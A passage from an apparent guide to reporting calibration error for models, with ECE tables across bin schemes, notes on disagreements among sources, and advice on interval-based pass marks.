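| Bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Correct | Frequency minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.42 | 41 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.55 | 49 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.64 | 55 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.72 | 60 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.78 | 66 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.84 | 71 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 100 | 0.89 | 78 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.93 | 85 | −0.08 |
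| 9 | 100 | 0.96 | 90 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 97 | −0.02 |

It would end with the score under other bins:

| Bins | ECE | Calibrated model, average | Calibrated model, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-mass | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 10 equal-mass (main) | 0.080 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| 20 equal-mass | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| 50 equal-mass | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.075 |

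The model is overconfident in every bin, so errors don't cancel when bins are merged, and the measured calibration error is the same with five bins as with ten. The higher value with 50 bins is consistent with extra noise. The squared calibration error is about 0.006, so perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score only from 0.190 to about 0.184. Most of the Brier score comes from questions on which the model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

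A table that compares several models has room for less. One row and a note can carry the essentials:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Calibrated model, 95th percentile | Debiased L2 (90% interval) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 69.2% | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.078 (0.045–0.101) | 0.190 |

*Note: n = 1,000; top answer; ECE is L1 with ten equal-mass bins, fixed in advance; ties kept together; no recalibration; script version 1.2.*

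### Where the advice conflicts

Equal-mass bins, which Nixon et al. and Roelofs et al. favour, are the better default for a confident classifier. Many papers keep 15 equal-width bins, which makes their results easier to compare with older ones, and a report can add that score in one line. If a model outputs only a few distinct confidence values, one bin per value is better than either scheme.

Opinions also differ on whether a formula or the data should set the number of bins. Moore and colleagues use the sweep method to set it from the data, to reduce the bias. The method was built for cases where accuracy rises steadily with confidence, but this isn't guaranteed for many of their confidences, which come from measures such as entropy (how spread out the model's probabilities are). The number of bins it sets can also differ between models. For both reasons, the sweep result is more useful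 as a second figure, beside one computed with a fixed number of bins, than as the only figure.

An interval for calibration error is more informative than a p-value, whether the sample is large or small, because it shows how large the error could be. *A comprehensive review* points out that with enough data a significance test will reject any real model, since none is perfectly calibrated. A test on a small sample can miss a real difference. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* used 1,000 questions, which were too few for a significant result, and estimates that detecting a difference in ECE of 0.006 would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000.

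Sources disagree most about whether to report ECE at all. The relplot package's developers recommend SmoothECE instead. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* analyses cumulative measures, which sum the differences between outcome and confidence in order of confidence and so need no bins. calzone's documentation treats ECE as a rough estimate and advises reporting it with measures that do not depend on binning. This is the most practical advice for now, because readers who want to compare a new model with published ones will usually find only ECE for the published models.

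### Pass marks

A perfectly calibrated model can fail a requirement such as "ECE below 0.05". The table shows how often such a model would pass if it had the same mix of confidences as the invented model. The figures are approximate and assume equal-mass bins.

| Cases | Bins | Average ECE of a calibrated model | Chance of scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.064 | 20% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.040 | 83% |
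| 1,000 | 10 | 0.028 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.063 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.020 | over 99% |

Poorly calibrated models can also meet the pass mark. Nixon and colleagues' 450/550 classifier, with a true error of 0.465, would pass easily with ten equal-width bins. A developer who may choose the bins can often determine the result, and the choice of norm can also change it. The invented model scores 0.080 with L1 and 0.089 with L2, so it would meet a limit of 0.085 only with L1.

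A workable pass mark specifies the predictions, bins, norm and minimum sample size, and applies to an interval instead of a single score. It might require the upper end of the 90% interval for the debiased error to be below 0.05. The invented model fails because its interval runs from 0.045 to 0.101, but that interval includes 0.05, so the true error could still be below the limit. The rule must specify whether such a model is rejected or tested on more cases. Requiring the upper end to be below the limit puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has a reason to collect more data.

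The rule should also name the groups it applies to. Laya's pooled ECE of 0.073 would meet a limit of 0.10, but on questions with 11 or more options, its average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 72%. Software that accepts any answer with confidence above 90% would therefore accept many wrong answers from that group.
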